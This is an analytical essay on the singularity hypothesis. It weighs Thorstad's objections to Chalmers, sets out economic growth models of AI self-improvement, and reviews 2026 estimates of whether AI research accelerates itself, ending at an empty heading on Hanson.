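In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the proportionality thesis the attention Chalmers had wanted for it, but argues against it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes how fast their intelligence will grow after that, and for how long.

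The hypothesis Thorstad attacks has three parts: the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow, this growth will accelerate, and it will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and human history has changed fundamentally. Growth can accelerate in two senses. Exponential growth adds more each year at a constant percentage rate. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate also rises, and the quantity approaches infinity as a definite date nears. Thorstad's example of hyperbolic growth is a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

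Chalmers's conclusion requires nothing like this. Thorstad notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he treats this as a sign that exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. But twenty years is well within the decades that Chalmers allows. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, and "decades" means fifty years, growth of 9.7% a year is enough. Growth need not be exponential, either. Machines that started at the level of the best human and gained twice that person's intelligence every year would also reach AI++ within fifty years.

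So the claim Thorstad attacks is stronger than Chalmers's conclusion, but not much stronger than the premises Chalmers uses to support that conclusion. In its ratio form, the proportionality thesis makes intelligence grow exponentially with each generation, and it has to hold for dozens of generations. If Thorstad is right, Chalmers loses his main reason for the amplification premise, but the premise could still be true.

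### The burden of proof

Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. So it isn't enough to show that very fast growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations support it.

He illustrates the danger with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026. The projections Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100, and the actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

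This is a good reason to distrust Bostrom's eighteen-month figure. It is a weaker reason to distrust Chalmers's claim, which is more modest and so needs less evidence. Some technical quantities have grown much faster than 9.7% a year for half a century, though no large economy has grown even that fast for that long. By Thorstad's own figures, the number of transistors on the best chips rose by about 41% a year between 1972 and 2022. But Chalmers lacks evidence that intelligence behaves like transistor counts rather than like population.

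### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are near the surface and easily fooled. Later ones are deeper and warier, and a catch that used to take minutes takes days. Many social scientists think that nearly all research eventually becomes like this, so that each discovery takes more work than the last. Thorstad gives three examples:

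- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s it yielded less than one.
- Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.
- Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Chips went on doubling in capacity every two years only because companies put vastly more labour and money into the work.

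The drug figures exaggerate the effect because regulators now demand larger and more expensive trials, which would raise costs even if ideas were as easy to find as ever. The chip figures are better evidence, but they also show how much growth can continue while research gets harder. Doubling every two years for forty-three years produced a roughly three-millionfold improvement, even though research productivity fell eighteenfold.

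Thorstad replies that the chip industry achieved this through increases in effort that it can't sustain. But a self-improving AI, unlike a chip factory, makes a product that can do the research. If each generation of machines supplies more or better researchers, effort rises along with difficulty. Thorstad is right that this doesn't prevent fishing-out, which is a feature of problems and not of the agents who work on them. The Chalmers argument depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty, which economists have tried to model and measure.

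He also warns that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many cycles, but whether it does depends on the size of the decline. If each generation takes 5% more research than the last, the forty-ninth takes about ten times as much as the first. Machines far more capable than people might manage that. If the increase is 20%, the forty-ninth generation takes about 6,300 times as much.

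Finally, the fishing argument is about the pace of discovery, while the proportionality thesis is about what a designer could eventually achieve. If ideas get harder to find, that first casts doubt on Chalmers's claim that each advance will come "soon after" the last. It threatens the thesis itself only if some improvements stay out of reach however long the designer works. Thorstad says that diminishing productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If so, diminishing productivity gives no strong reason to doubt AI+.

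### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if nine-tenths of an algorithm can run faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. When the improvable part takes up a share *s* of the original time and becomes *k* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

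1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If the part being sped up takes 90% of the original time (*s* = 0.9), making it ten times as fast gives an overall speed-up of 5.3, and making it a thousand times as fast gives only 9.9. Some parts of building better AI are hard to speed up, such as mining materials, constructing factories and generating power. Thorstad thinks people may well speed these up, but not by a factor of thousands overnight.

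He first says that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in summing up his case he says it is enough to "halt an intelligence explosion". The stronger wording is fair if an explosion must keep accelerating. The difference matters for Chalmers, because a process that bottlenecks limit to ten times its present speed could still produce a great many generations in fifty years.

Thorstad also uses chips to illustrate physical limits. Packing in more transistors takes more energy, and the circuits can overheat. New factories cost billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times the diameter of a typical atom, and at that scale quantum effects begin to interfere. Most experts therefore expected the regular doubling to end soon, if it hadn't ended already, and Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles.

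Thorstad is surely right that progress in transistors will eventually meet physical limits. But those limits don't cap intelligence at any particular level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than current machines use, so physics evidently allows much more intelligence per unit of energy than engineers now get. The objection needs an estimate of where the limit lies, and Thorstad doesn't offer one.

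Chalmers says a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater, which keeps a system from using a capacity it has, or as a sign that the system never had the capacity. If a shortage of energy or money counts as a defeater, it can stop the explosion without making any of his premises false.

### Exponential inputs and linear results

Thorstad's last reason is his most original. He argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than processing speed and memory, whose rapid growth is often cited by people who expect an explosion. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly.

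Thorstad's other illustration is the transistor count, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He says anyone who accepts that figure has to explain what "intelligent" means here and why that kind of intelligence should bring proportionate skill in design.

The survey supports a weaker conclusion than he draws from it, because progress that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. Strength at chess and Go is usually measured in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years is making linear progress in points but exponential progress in its odds against a fixed opponent. Weather forecasting has a different problem. Its accuracy has an upper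 limit, so it can't grow exponentially for long, however intelligent the forecaster.

Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that does show consistent exponential improvement. By 2026 there was at least one candidate, Sherburn's test of how efficiently models choose experiments in AI research. The leading models' skill on this test had been doubling about every three months, and the test has the advantage of measuring a skill used in designing AI. But that rate had lasted for only about a year, and Thorstad asks for growth that continues through many orders of magnitude.

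The proportionality thesis relates a designer's intelligence to the intelligence of what it designs. It does not say that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power, and Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the main obstacle. Thorstad's evidence bears on the thesis indirectly. If each equal step in intelligence takes ten times as much computing power as the last, six steps take a million times as much, and a brilliant designer may know what to build but lack the computing power to build it. Better algorithms could reduce the amount needed, but finding them takes research, which may also get harder.

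### Two charges against the Turing example

Against all this, Thorstad finds that Chalmers offers one observation. He brings two charges against it.

One problem with Chalmers's Turing example is that it covers only a single moment in the history of computing. Sceptics can agree that the thesis held then while denying that it will continue to hold through a long process of self-improvement. It was also the most favourable moment Chalmers could have picked, because nobody in Turing's day had yet taken the easy ideas, used up the resources or run into the bottlenecks.

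This charge succeeds. Chalmers can weaken it by assuming proportionality for only a hundred generations or so, as he does elsewhere in the paper, but one case from the beginning of a field is weak evidence about the twentieth generation, let alone the hundredth.

The other charge is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design capacity. His thesis is about what follows from greater intelligence, but the example begins with a difference in design capacity. Thorstad says that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but far less able to design a computer. Anyone who holds that intelligence brings proportionate design skill would have to explain why these people had less of it than Turing.

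Chalmers could drop the word "intelligence" and claim only that a better designer designs better designers, as he does in his argument about capacity G. Thorstad replies that the Turing example then fails, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any design capacity, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person. Turing's achievements, he argues, suggest that he was enormously better.

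The arithmetic doesn't help Chalmers either. If an average person would have designed nothing, the ratio of Turing's result to that person's is infinite on any scale, so it can't show whether a 10% advantage brings a 10% gain. Chalmers also credits one man with something many people were working towards. The German engineer Konrad Zuse had a working programmable computer in 1941 without relying on Turing's work. Without Turing, the world would probably have had computers a little later, rather than "nothing of importance".

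This shows that Chalmers gave almost no evidence for the thesis, not that the thesis is false. Better evidence, which nobody had in 2010, would come from having designers of measurably different ability work on the same problem with the same resources, and having other people compare their products.

### Walsh and Yampolskiy

Walsh objected in 2016 that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it, which is a more general version of the charge of confusion. A grandmaster's skill at chess doesn't make her good at writing chess programs, and the programmers whose program beat the world champion could not have beaten him themselves. If people can so easily have one ability without the other, a machine might exceed everyone at most tasks and still be poor at designing its successor.

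Yampolskiy replied to all six of Walsh's objections and thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did, but he conceded a good deal on this objection. Against it, he pointed to the advantages of software over biology.

Those advantages make improvement easier to attempt, but they don't show that a more intelligent system will be better at it. Chalmers's thesis offers a more direct answer because it allows for "increases of a certain sort". Laboratories can train a system to do AI research and keep the versions that do it best, rather than raise intelligence in general and hope that skill in design comes with it. Walsh's distinction would then matter less, because the machine's task would be improving machines. It would still be unclear whether each gain at that task led to another as large.

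*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records two more of Walsh's arguments. The first is about how to measure the growth of intelligence. In the second, Walsh asks why the human level should be special, as people who expect a sudden take-off near that level seem to assume. For Chalmers, that level is special only because humans are the first designers. A machine as good at AI research as its builders can carry on their work, whatever its other abilities.

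### A weaker hypothesis

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answered the recent critics in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). The philosophical half of the paper distinguishes a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has considerably stronger arguments in its favour, and faces much weaker objections. If they are right, most of the practical concern would remain even if the critics were correct about hyperbolic growth.

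Thorstad rejects this kind of reply. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview for the podcast Into AI Safety recorded in October 2025, he complained that people, whom he did not name, had been "peddling the weak singularity hypothesis". He describes this as the claim that AI will improve until it reaches general intelligence, without the further claims that growth will accelerate or that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He doesn't object to anyone defending the weak hypothesis, but he considers it a different claim that needs a separate discussion, and he thinks the word "weak" lets people back away from their earlier claims. Until very recently, he says, everybody agreed that the singularity meant accelerating growth that ends in a discontinuity.

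Some earlier writers used the word his way. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, equates the singularity with acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence together. Hutter (2012) was stricter and defined an intelligence singularity as infinite intelligence in finite time. Chalmers, however, used the word for Good's recursive process, both in 2010 and in the Reply, and his definitions do not require growth to accelerate.

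Chalmers's conclusion therefore fits neither hypothesis as Thorstad describes them. It is as ambitious as the strong hypothesis about how intelligent machines will become, but as modest as the weak one about the shape of the growth. Defending only the weak hypothesis is not enough to establish his conclusion, which could still be true if the strong hypothesis were false.

Thorstad's conclusion is also more moderate than some of his language. Early in his paper he says that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but by the end he claims only that it would be inappropriate, at this time, to place substantial confidence in it. His five reasons and his criticism of the Turing example support only the second claim. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad explained that he leaves his personal probabilities out of his academic papers when the arguments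 there don't adequately support them. When he calls an argument inconclusive, he wants readers to judge for themselves how weak it is.

In the 2025 interview he declined to forecast the course of AI. He said that sceptics, too, had embarrassed themselves by announcing that AI would never do something that it did six months later. He also agreed with Chalmers that it is not enough for critics to object that "intelligence" has no clear meaning, since a composite of a hundred reasoning tests could take its place.

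*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position between the two camps. It judges the most extreme take-off scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the capabilities of AI models enough to matter for safety. Thorstad acknowledged in the interview that a few groups had built growth models to oppose his, but said he more often met other responses. The second half of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper tries to answer him with a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

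## Models and measurements of whether AI progress feeds itself

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's model belongs to a family of models that economists built to explain long-run growth. Chalmers asked whether more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, which nobody can measure directly. The economists ask how much a technology improves when the research behind it doubles, which they can estimate from historical data.

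### Why growth can speed up while ideas get harder to find

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it has two main quantities. *A* is the efficiency of AI software, so when *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. *R* is research effort. The amount by which *A* improves each year is

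*c* × *R*ʷ × *A*¹⁻ᵈ

where *c* is a constant. Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

*g* = *c* × *R*ʷ / *A*ᵈ

If *w* is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because some of them repeat one another's work. If *d* is above zero, ideas get harder to find, and the same researchers improve *A* by a smaller percentage each year. *A* then keeps growing at a steady rate only if research effort rises fast enough to compensate.

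The returns parameter, *r*, is *w*/*d*. When growth is steady, *r* also equals the growth rate of efficiency (*A*) divided by the growth rate of effort (*R*), so it is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort.

Thorstad's chip figures make *r* about 5, which is surprisingly high given that ideas were getting much harder to find. Research productivity fell eighteenfold, so the industry needed about eighteen times as much research, or 4.2 doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21.5 times. Growth did not accelerate, because better chips did not bring the industry proportionately more researchers.

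Suppose that AI systems take over all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. When *A* doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* doubles too. Growth is then proportional to *A*ʷ⁻ᵈ. As *A* rises, growth speeds up if *r* is above 1, because *w* is then larger than *d*. It slows down if *r* is below 1 and stays constant if *r* is exactly 1.

For example, suppose that *w* is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

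| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra effort needed after each doubling | 2.38 times as much | 1.74 times as much |
| Extra researchers after each doubling | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Second doubling | 14.3 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 24 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 57 months | 3.4 months |
| Time for all ten, a thousandfold gain | 24.6 years | 5.8 years |

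Ideas get harder to find in both columns. In the right-hand one, each doubling raises the effort needed for the next by 74% but raises the supply of researchers by 100%, so the next doubling comes sooner. If this went on for ever, efficiency would become infinite after 7.7 years. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove a general version of the result. If capability *I* always improves at a speed of at least *a* × *I*ᵖ, with *a* a positive constant and *p* above 1, it becomes infinite within a time of

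*I*₀¹⁻ᵖ / (*a* × (*p* − 1))

where *I*₀ is the starting level. They also show that limits on power, memory and bandwidth can rule this out, so the formula is best read as a description of growth before it meets such limits.

Chalmers does not need *r* to be above 1. Even in the left-hand column, where growth keeps slowing, efficiency rises a thousandfold in under 25 years, well within his "decades". The more serious difficulty for him is that *A* is not intelligence. Doubling it yields more researchers, or faster ones, and Chalmers stipulates that speed does not count. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) acknowledge that to get from an explosion in the number of AIs to an explosion in their intelligence, they must also assume that intelligence keeps rising, without limit, as effective training compute (physical computing power multiplied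 by software efficiency) rises. In the terms of Chalmers's later argument, *A* would be the capacity that explodes, and intelligence would have to track it.

It is also disputable whether doubling efficiency doubles research effort. When Kirk-Giannini discussed his paper with readers online, one objected that identical copies of an AI are not like newly hired people, who bring different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented researcher would start out alike but could retrain and have new ideas, whereas a laboratory that kept hiring would have to settle for less and less able people. The reader agreed that a few copies would help but thought a company staffed entirely by them would share all the original researcher's blind spots. If doubling the copies raised effective effort by only 74%, *r* would have to exceed 1.25 for growth to accelerate.

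### What the estimates show

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson take figures for *r* from *Estimating Idea Production*, a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. They put *r* at 1.51 for linear programming, a mathematical technique for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. A reader who checked the survey found a median of 1.077 and noticed that a 90% interval printed as 0.082 to 2.42 should begin at 0.82.

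Kirk-Giannini corrected the interval by changing one number from 1.58 to 1.66. He said he had meant to use the survey's "naive" estimates, which come from a simpler calculation, because he was a little suspicious of the more complex statistical model. The 1.58 had come from the complex model by mistake. None of this moves an estimate across 1. But the gap between 1.51 and 1.08 is large when the question is whether *r* exceeds 1, and it seems to come from the choice of method.

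Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a new estimate and compares it with earlier ones by Erdil's group, by Davidson with Daniel Eth and with Thomas Houlden, and by Ho with Parker Whitfill:

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
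| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | Not given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. The estimates are not independent, since several share authors, methods or data.

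Tadepalli's calculation shows how fragile these estimates are. He estimates efficiency growth mainly from how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions has fallen, combined with three estimates from model training. The result is 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. For research effort, he uses the growth in staff at leading laboratories, which is 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives 1.07.

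The answer depends heavily on the figure used for efficiency. With the same growth in staff, efficiency that rose 1.5-fold a year would make *r* about 0.5, and a threefold rise would make it about 1.3. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts the yearly gain at about sixfold, which would make *r* about 2.1. But that figure is for efficiency in training models, whereas Tadepalli's argument concerns efficiency in running them, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support.

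### Whether thinking can replace experiments

These estimates treat research as something people do by thinking, but AI researchers also test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* acknowledges that if experiments matter, and better software does not greatly reduce the computing power they need, the simple model overstates the case for runaway growth.

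How much this matters depends on whether thinking and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, researchers can get by with less computing power by thinking harder, for example by choosing experiments better or running them at a smaller scale. If they are complements, extra thinking soon adds almost nothing without more experiments, like extra cooks in a kitchen with one oven.

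Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input, such as thinking, can replace another, such as computing power. Suppose the two start out equally important, and AI multiplies the amount of thinking by 100 while computing power stays fixed. Effective research effort then rises about thirtyfold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it less than doubles, however much more thinking is added.

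Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for an explosion in each case. When σ is above 1, it is the usual one, that *r* exceeds 1. When σ is exactly 1, the threshold is higher, because only part of research effort grows with *A*. When σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as the field advances, by enough that human researchers alone could set off an explosion. They find that fairly implausible, so they think a σ below 1 nearly rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

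They then estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, so the two inputs are good substitutes. But the largest models also grew. If researchers need experiments close to the size of those models, the price of one experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, as they would if they could not do without the experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

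The data cannot show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power. They assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu concede that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot.

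Many analysts use a middle case. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If AI doubles the labour while computing power stays fixed, progress speeds up by 46% instead of 100%. In this model, the threshold for *r* rises from 1 to about 1.8. Of the central values in the table above, only Ho and Whitfill's for language models exceeds that.

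AI might also ease the bottleneck by getting more out of each experiment. Whitfill and Wu allow researchers to learn about large models from small ones, and note that this doesn't change their conditions if AI is no better at it than people are. If AI kept getting better at it, the effective number of experiments would grow even with a fixed stock of chips. This must have a limit, because a small experiment cannot reveal an effect that appears only in large models, but nobody knows where the limit is.

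A lack of training compute could also stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones, by about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, an algorithm helps only if there is enough training compute to use it. AI researchers could then keep inventing better algorithms while the models they trained on a fixed stock of chips stopped improving.

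### More researchers or better ones

Tadepalli also objects that the standard model lets quantity replace quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work a chip does on the research tasks AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform.

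An explosion needs AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks very quickly, but progress is still held up by the tasks people have to do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, which leaves less computing power for each. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and growth accelerates only if both are above 1. The 1.07 in the table is the *r* for efficiency.

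Tadepalli measures capability by the "time horizon" tracked by the evaluation nonprofit METR. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes successfully half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to computing power. These estimates give a capability return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

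Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the ranges he considered plausible. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The result is more useful for showing what researchers should measure. No combination in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

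His model makes two assumptions that affect the result in opposite directions. It leaves out experiments and training, so it cannot show whether a shortage of computing power for either would prevent an explosion. It also holds the stock of chips and the number of human researchers constant, although both are growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower loop through the economy, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which are used to build better AI. Software progress and investment together might sustain an acceleration even if software progress alone cannot.

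### Which evidence from 2026 is about feedback

Evidence that AI progress feeds itself has to show that better AI speeds up research and that this faster research leads to better AI. Fast progress alone is not enough, because people can also produce it by spending more money and hiring more researchers.

Much of the evidence people cite shows only that AI progress is fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for better algorithms, then round the result down from 11.25. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billionfold in a decade. But the growth they describe has been a steady exponential, which the standard model predicts when people keep increasing their effort, whether *r* is 0.5 or 2. Genewein and colleagues treat acceleration through recursive improvement as a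 further possibility, and expect frictions would eventually bend the curve into an S-shape.

A speed-up in AI progress is more suggestive of a feedback loop, but it too can have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason at length before answering. A new training method could raise the rate of progress once, whereas a loop with *r* above 1 would keep raising it.

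Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, though computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If he is right, a software loop could speed up a large part of AI progress. His claim does not show whether people or AI systems found the better algorithms. The curve he published tracks how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training, so it leaves out any gains from reinforcement learning.

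*TasteVal* comes closer, because it measures skill at choosing experiments, which AI research uses. On Sherburn's scale, doubling this skill has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so this skill's doubling every three months is direct evidence about the experiment bottleneck. If that trend carried over to the laboratories' own research, a shortage of chips for experiments would matter less and less.

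It may not carry over fully. Each problem in the test runs on a single chip and has a quick, reliable score. In versions of four problems that withheld the scoring method, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drops were not statistically significant. The drops were proportionally similar, so they suggest that progress on messier problems starts from a lower level, not that it is slower. The models were also worse at judging the significance of results than the best people, who checked how much scores varied by chance before believing a small improvement.

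None of the 540 model solutions that Sherburn and his co-author classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. Most of the better ones combined known techniques. The human experts did not invent anything under the same limits either, so the models did no worse than people in this respect. But the test therefore cannot show whether AI will find the deeper ideas that further progress may need.

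The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which better research skill alone can drive a runaway. When Sherburn put the new doubling time into it, the probability of such a runaway rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These changes show how much the forecast depends on research skill, but they are not evidence that the loop exists, because the model already assumes that better research skill leads to better AI. Sherburn also describes the calculation as a naive extrapolation.

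The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on unusually close access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. This estimate covers half of the loop, the step from better AI to faster research. Outsiders cannot check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

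Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks 80% is too high an estimate of AI's share of the acceleration. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. When he counts that computing power as a separate cause, AI's share falls below half. He is right to count it separately for a loop that runs on software alone, with the number of chips fixed. But if Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more valuable, they are part of the wider loop that runs through investment.

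Cunningham and colleagues try to model the whole feedback loop. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index and ask how much a one-point gain must raise research productivity for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They take *r* to be about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and they estimate how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. From these, they calculate that each one-point gain must raise research productivity by about 15%.

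To see how close AI is to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models released more than a year apart, which differ by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive by the end of this period, while evidence from its start showed no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching the 15% threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

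Recent gains may be larger than early ones, which an average over 16 points can hide. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests the company finds AI much more useful than before, but also means research effort is growing faster than assumed in the historical figures. If efficiency does not grow faster too, the returns to research are lower than those figures imply.

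Even a loop that passes the threshold might improve only some abilities, or improve them only for a while. AI may speed up work with quick, clear tests, such as making code run faster on a chip. If that code is already half as efficient as it can be, its efficiency can only double before progress has to come from somewhere else. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They think progress is more likely to accelerate in the near term in abilities like programming and mathematics than in all the abilities the economy uses.

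Better estimates depend mostly on data that only the laboratories have, including how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly reporting how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates computing power, and gives a first set of figures. Detecting an acceleration would require a series of these figures, and might be possible if the series also recorded how much each new model sped up work on its successor.

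## What counts as a defeater, and defeaters that lie in circumstances

The evidence about feedback concerns what AI systems and their makers can do. A laboratory might be able to build a far more intelligent machine but never build it, because a war destroys its data centre or its directors lose interest. Chalmers allows for such cases by qualifying every line of his argument with "absent defeaters".

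His definition of a defeater, as anything that keeps people or machines from exercising a capacity they have to create intelligent systems, rests on a principle that he states in a footnote. Someone who has the capacity to do something, is sufficiently motivated and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. In symbols:

(capacity and motivation and favourable circumstances) → action

If an agent has the capacity to act but does not, it must lack either the motivation or favourable circumstances. Every defeater is therefore motivational or situational, and some are both. For example, a nuclear war might destroy the chip factories and turn the survivors against technology.

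People sometimes fail at things they can do and want to do, as when a laboratory botches a training run. Such failures are consistent with the principle, because bad luck is an unfavourable circumstance and the laboratory can try again. But anyone could protect the principle from every counterexample by deciding after each failure that the agent must not have wanted success enough. To avoid this, we have to judge motivation and circumstances separately from the result, for example by looking at the laboratory's budget and whether its computers were working.

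### Why a war does not refute a premise

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three groups:

| Obstacle | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Each gain in intelligence leads to one half as large | The amplification premise is false |
| Correlation | Machines get vastly better at programming but not at medicine | Something explodes, but not what people care about |
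| Manifestation (a defeater) | A nuclear war destroys the chip industry | AI++ does not arrive, though every premise may be true |

According to the amplification premise, AI++ will follow AI+ within decades unless a defeater intervenes. The premise would be false only if AI+ existed, nothing interfered, and decades passed without AI++. This would happen if each gain in intelligence were half the size of the one before. A war that prevented AI++ would not make the premise false, because the war would have interfered, just as a wet match that fails to light is no evidence against the claim that dry matches light when struck.

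Chalmers was inclined to think that manifestation obstacles were the most serious of the three. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, such as disinclination or a ban.

### Whether the conclusion is trivial

After Chalmers's talk in New York, Pigliucci complained about the defeaters as well as the undefined terms. By his account, Chalmers told the audience that a defeater was more or less anything people or nature could do to stop the development of AI. Pigliucci thought this reduced the argument to the claim that something will happen unless something prevents it.

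The published definition is narrower and does not count a lack of capacity as a defeater. Chalmers points out that his conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that would prevent a singularity counted. Under the narrower definition, the conclusion rules out a future that many sceptics expect, in which well-funded laboratories try for four centuries, uninterrupted by war, and never produce AI++. Pigliucci had also asked for a classification of defeaters, and the paper supplies one.

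He was right that the conclusion doesn't establish how likely AI++ is. A reader who gives the three premises a joint probability of 0.51, as in the earlier example, still has to estimate the chance that no defeater will intervene. If that chance is 0.7, the argument supports a probability of only about 0.36 that AI++ will arrive this way. Chalmers accepts that supporters of the singularity have to argue that there will be no defeaters, just as opponents have to identify the obstacle they rely on.

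### Hanson's complaint that the conclusion is too weak

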